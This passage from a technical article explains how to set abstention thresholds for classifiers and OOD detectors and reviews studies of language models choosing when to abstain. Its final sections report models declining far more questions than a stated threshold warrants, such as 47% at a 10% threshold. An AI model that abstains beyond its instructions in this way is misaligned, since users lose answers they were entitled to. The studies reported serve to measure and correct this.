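Finding that better threshold takes labelled inputs but no calibration. One adds up the total cost at each threshold and takes the cheapest, which depends only on the order of the scores. (As with any threshold, the labelled inputs should be separate from the test set.)

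### A good score that is not worth using

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, but abstaining on an unrelated input is the right response. In the running example, suppose the penalty for abstaining is 0 on an unrelated input and 1 on a related one, and every answer to an unrelated input counts as wrong. The detector abstains on 70 related inputs. It lets through 98 wrong answers to related inputs and 60 answers to unrelated ones, so its total penalty is 70 + 158w, where w is the penalty for each wrong answer.

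Always abstaining costs 700 for any w. Never abstaining gives 440 wrong answers and costs 440w. A random score with abstention rate a pays, on average, a weighted average of the two:

expected cost = a × 700 + (1 − a) × 440w.

| | Wrong answer costs 2 | Wrong answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, 310 inputs flagged | 386 | 860 |
| Random score, same abstention rate | 824 | 1,735 |
| Always abstain | 700 | 700 |
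| Never abstain | 880 | 2,200 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 2, the detector has by far the lowest overall penalty. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 5, the detector's overall penalty is still half that of random abstention, but switching the classifier off would give a lower one than either. At this threshold, the detector is worth using only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 0.25 and 4 times the penalty for a needless abstention.

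The expected loss of random abstention is a weighted average of the expected losses of the two fixed policies, so it can never be lower than both. The fixed policy with the lower expected loss is therefore the right baseline for deciding whether to use a detector.

The score may still be useful at a different threshold. In the sweep described earlier, the detector could flag 500 inputs, 282 of them unrelated and 218 related. This adds 42 unrelated and 148 related inputs to the original flags. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 23 of those 148, the same proportion as among all the related inputs the detector originally let through. The higher threshold then prevents 65 wrong answers but adds 148 abstentions on related inputs, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 148/65, or about 2.3, times as bad as an abstention on a related input.

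If a wrong answer counts as much as 5 needless abstentions, the loss with 500 flags is 218 + 93 × 5 = 683, slightly less than the loss from always abstaining. If it counts as much as 2, the loss is 404, and the original threshold is better. The same calculation works anywhere on the curve. Raising the threshold reduces the loss as long as the number of wrong answers the next group of flags prevents, multiplied by this weight, is greater than the number of needless abstentions it adds.

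### Setting a threshold without prices

Many organisations can't say what a wrong answer costs compared with an abstention. They may find it easier to set a limit:

- A cap on errors. If at most a quarter of the answers may be wrong, the running threshold qualifies, because 158 of its 690 answers (22.9%) are wrong. Among all the thresholds that qualify, the best is the one that answers the most inputs.
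- A cap on abstentions. If people can review 310 of every 1,000 inputs, the threshold goes at the 31st percentile of the scores. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe this as the usual procedure, with the percentile taken from held-out data. It needs no labels.
- A fixed recall. The threshold goes where the detector flags, say, 80% of a labelled sample of unrelated inputs. Fixing the false alarm rate instead requires only a sample of related inputs, which is usually easier to get.

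With a random score, 44% of the answers given are wrong at every threshold, so a lower cap on errors can be met only by luck or by answering nothing. A cap on abstentions or a fixed recall can still be met, but the remaining answers are wrong just as often.

In the 2021 paper that also introduced SELE, Franc and colleagues prove that explicit penalties for errors and abstentions, a cap on errors and a cap on abstentions all lead to the same kind of rule. For a given classifier, the system should answer the inputs with the lowest expected loss and abstain on the rest, and only the cut-off differs. Under a cap on abstentions, for example, if a system answers one input and abstains on another that it is less likely to get wrong, swapping the two decisions lowers the expected number of errors without changing the abstention rate. A score is therefore sufficient if it ranks the inputs by expected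 loss.

When several inputs have the same confidence score, a threshold alone may not produce the exact abstention rate wanted. Suppose a model rates its confidence from 1 to 5, with 20% of inputs at 1 and another 22% at 2. To abstain on exactly 31%, it has to withhold all the answers rated 1 and a random half of those rated 2. Franc and colleagues include this kind of randomisation in their optimal rule. Within the tied group, the system is using a random score, since its own score doesn't distinguish between the inputs.

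### Hard inputs and unrelated inputs together

The proofs in that paper assume that every input is related. If some are not, the system has two reasons to abstain, and the costs from the running example determine how to combine them. For a particular input, let q be the probability that it is unrelated, and let e be the probability that the classifier would be wrong if it is related. Answering costs qw + (1 − q)ew on average, and abstaining costs 1 − q. Dividing both by (1 − q)w gives the rule

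answer if e + q/(1 − q) < 1/w.

The second term is the odds that the input is unrelated. For example, an input with e = 0.10 and q = 0.20 has a sum of 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. The system should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 2, which sets the limit at 0.50, but abstain if the penalty is 5, which lowers the limit to 0.20. If q is 0, the rule reduces to Chow's.

For an input with e = 0.02 and q = 0.50, the sum is 1.02, so the system should abstain at either abstention penalty. Yet the classifier could give its chosen class a probability of 0.98, because that probability is conditional on one of the known classes being right.

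Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove the general version, in which answering an unrelated input, abstaining on it and abstaining on a related input each have their own cost. They write the odds as

q/(1 − q) = u/(1 − u) × g,

where u is the unrelated share and g is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more common such an input is among unrelated inputs than among related ones. They also show that limits on the error rates lead to the same weighted sum of expected loss and likelihood ratio, with weights that depend on the limits.

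*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024), a concurrent paper, derives an equivalent rule. The rule reduces to Chow's rule if answering an unrelated input carries no penalty, and to a threshold on g alone if only detecting unrelated inputs matters. Between these two cases, the right threshold on the maximum softmax probability varies from input to input, so a single fixed threshold can't be optimal in general. The paper shows that a fixed threshold can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, even when the unrelated inputs are new classes from the same domain.

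A synthetic example from the 2023 paper illustrates the effect of combining the two quantities. The system must answer at least 70% of related inputs and at most 20% of unrelated ones. The last column gives its error rate on the related inputs it answers. OSCR is an area like the AUROC, but a related input counts as a success only if the system also classifies it correctly.

| Score | AUROC | OSCR | Error rate |
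|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.157 |
| Fixed mixture of the two | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.143 |
| Expected loss only | 0.76 | 0.86 | Cannot meet the limits |
| Mixture adjusted to the limits | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.133 |

The AUROC and the OSCR rank the first three scores in opposite orders. Neither ranks the fixed mixture first, although it has the lowest error rate of the three under these limits. Someone who already knows the limits should therefore compare scores at those limits.

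The likelihood ratio is difficult to estimate because it depends on unrelated inputs that the system may never have seen. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no method trained only on related inputs can be guaranteed to come close to the optimal rule for every possible kind of unrelated input. This is because the same training data are compatible with many different kinds. The proof does not apply to methods that make assumptions about the unrelated inputs, but those methods depend on their assumptions being right.

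Unlabelled inputs from the running system can supply some of the missing information. The method in *SCOD* trains a second classifier to distinguish these inputs from a sample known to be related, and corrects for the related inputs among the unlabelled ones. Narasimhan and colleagues describe a similar approach. They also propose a simpler method for when only related inputs are available. It adds existing scores for errors and for unrelated inputs in the proportions given by the optimal rule, so its performance depends on the quality of both scores.

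### When the mix changes after the threshold is set

The optimal rule depends on the share of unrelated inputs, so a threshold chosen for one mix can be wrong for another. For example, an input that is equally common in both groups has g = 1. Suppose e = 0.10 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 2. If 30% of inputs are unrelated, the sum is 0.10 + 0.43 = 0.53, and the system should abstain on this input. If only 5% are unrelated, the sum is 0.15, and the same classifier should answer.

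Changing the mix of inputs can reverse the comparison with always abstaining, which had the lower total penalty in the original mix. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 inputs are unrelated and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 5. If the rates of the detector in the running example stay the same, it abstains on 95 related inputs and lets through 143 wrong answers, for a total penalty of 810. Always abstaining gives 950. The higher threshold, which flagged 500 inputs in the original mix, was better than the original threshold there, but its total penalty is now slightly higher, at about 820.

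A fixed threshold can also stop meeting a limit when the mix of inputs changes. If the unrelated share rises from 30% to 60%, the share of wrong answers rises from 22.9% to 36.7%, which breaks the cap of 25%. The abstention rate rises from 31% to 52%, so the reviewers receive 520 inputs instead of 310. Recall and the false alarm rate don't depend on the mix, so they stay at 80% and 10%. Franc and colleagues (2023) make the corresponding point about their optimal rules. Limits on recall and the false alarm rate give a rule that doesn't depend on the unrelated share, while a limit on precision gives one that does.

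Recomputing the percentile would bring the abstention rate back to 31%, but this could make the decisions worse. At that rate, the system abstains on 310 of every 1,000 inputs. If 600 of the 1,000 were unrelated, it would have to answer at least 290 unrelated inputs. If only 50 were unrelated, it would have to abstain on at least 260 related ones.

### Should a good threshold be easy to find?

Even recall can change if the system receives a new kind of unrelated input. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) argues that benchmarks often hide this by testing each collection of unrelated images separately, which allows a different threshold for each. A deployed system has to use one threshold for all of them.

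They tested two detectors with CIFAR-10 as the related images. ODIN uses the maximum softmax probability after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image. SNGP is a network designed so that its uncertainty reflects an image's distance from the training data. They set one threshold to give 5% false alarms and another where the two error rates were equal on CIFAR-100, which served as validation data. The second gave 19.6% false alarms for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP.

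| Detector and unrelated images | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at the CIFAR-100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN, LSUN scenes | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN, SVHN house numbers | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, tiny ImageNet | 97.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP, LSUN scenes | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP, SVHN house numbers | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

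ODIN's first threshold looks excellent on tiny ImageNet but misses half of the house numbers. An AUROC of 89.9% is some indication that house numbers are harder, but the operator can't work out from it how many the threshold will miss.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric that favors detectors whose threshold can move without causing many more errors. The detectors score each input from 0 to 1, with higher scores for inputs that are more likely to be unrelated. The metric, called *AUTC* (area under the threshold curve), plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves, so lower is better. In their examples, two imaginary detectors both separate the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but one has an AUTC of 5% and the other 43%. The second gives the two groups scores that are close together, so a slightly misplaced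 threshold would cause many errors.

A short derivation shows what the AUTC measures. The area under the false alarm curve is the average score of the related inputs, and the area under the miss curve is 1 minus the average score of the unrelated ones. Therefore

AUTC = (1 − difference between the two average scores)/2.

A random score has an expected AUTC of 0.5, because related and unrelated inputs get the same score on average. An informative score can also have an AUTC close to 0.5. If a detector gives every related input 0.50 and every unrelated input 0.51, its AUTC is 0.495, but any threshold between those values separates the two groups without error.

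The metric is also easy to improve without improving the detector. If the detector in the running example replaced its scores with 1 for flagged inputs and 0 for the rest, its AUTC would be (0.10 + 0.20)/2, or 0.15, whatever it was before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is sensitive to such transformations. They add that it weights both kinds of mistake equally and may penalise well-calibrated scores, which should take intermediate values when the evidence is mixed.

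Threshold-free areas such as the AUROC avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. They suit comparisons made before anyone has settled the costs or the mix of inputs, but they can't show whether a threshold chosen today will still work on next month's inputs. The AUTC shows this only indirectly, and the paper that introduced it leaves open whether better separation makes detection more robust in practice. The paper's other recommendation, which has more support, is to choose one threshold without using the test images, apply it to every collection of unrelated inputs, and report both error rates for each.

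### Language models with an external threshold

Plaut and colleagues tested whether softmax confidence can guide abstention in language models. They gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, using two prompt wordings, and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option's token. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated.

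However, the more accurate models were better at ranking their own answers. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones averaged 52% for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, and 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. For the ten most accurate models, the AUROC differed from chance with a p-value below 0.0001 in 99 of 100 tests. These models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

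Plaut and colleagues then chose a confidence threshold for each model using only 20 labelled questions. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost either 1 or 2. They report that abstaining below the threshold scored substantially higher than answering every question, under both penalties.

Part of such an improvement can come from abstaining, even at random. With a penalty of 2, a model has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to earn a positive score by always answering, and eight of the 14 models had average accuracies too low for that. Llama 3 8B, with an accuracy of 58.6%, would score about −0.24 points per question. Withholding a random half of its answers would raise this to −0.12, and withholding all of them would raise it to 0. GPT-4 Turbo would score about +0.60, and random abstention would lower that on average. An improvement in a strong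 model is therefore better evidence that the confidence is useful.

### Language models that set their own threshold

A prompt can also give a language model the option to abstain and let the model decide when to use it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether confidence governs that decision. It first measured each model's confidence on 1,000 four-option factual questions with no option to abstain. It then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and advised the models to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

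GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and the change from one to the other was gradual. *Causal Evidence* tested the role of confidence more directly by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along the direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

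This is good evidence that the altered activity affects abstention. It is less clear that the activity represents confidence alone. The study ranked the questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the option to abstain, so the direction may also include a general tendency to abstain.

Using confidence to abstain doesn't guarantee a good policy. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all. With the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Random abstention would have left accuracy at about 63.7%, so GPT-4o was somewhat better than chance at choosing which questions to decline, but the gain was small given how many it declined. If the penalty is 1 point for an abstention and w points for a wrong answer, GPT-4o's policy loses 566 + 134w points per 1,000 questions. Always answering loses 363w and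 always abstaining loses 1,000, so the policy beats both only if w is between about 2.5 and 3.2.

The study also instructed the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow it exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half of the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions in that study at a threshold of 10%. Even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question.

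Moon tested a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which the prompt states a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 1 − t for an abstention, so answering gives the higher expected score when the probability of being right exceeds t. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

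Moon's main experiment covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. Each received 500 short factual questions at several thresholds. In half of the conditions, the prompt also told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
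|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply instruction | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply instruction | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A one-line instruction about the form of the reply raised abstention by 71 percentage points at a threshold of 0.75, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered abstention in both formats. Someone who measured only the abstention rate with the reply instruction would conclude that the models were cautious and might assume they were following the rule.

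With the reply instruction, 81% to 84% of the few remaining answers were right on average. When the same models had to answer every question in a larger set, they were right on 35% to 61%. So the models tended to abstain on questions they would have got wrong, but their abstention barely changed with the penalty for an error.

Moon also tested whether the models would apply the rule when they didn't have to estimate the probability themselves. Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers under the reply instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only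 about three percentage points.

Applying the threshold outside the model gave better control. Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, calibrated the probability it gave using labelled questions, and kept the answer only if the calibrated probability exceeded t. This system answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it scored 0.092 above always abstaining, compared with 0.025 for the models' own decisions under the reply instruction. The advantage almost disappeared at the higher thresholds.

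The calibration didn't always transfer to other questions. When Moon calibrated the system on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, it answered too often. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it abstained too often but still scored higher than the models' own decisions about whether to answer at a threshold of 0.5.

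Training a model to follow the stated threshold had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a less strict threshold that it was not trained on. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. However, it answered 93% when it was also asked to keep its reply to a few words.
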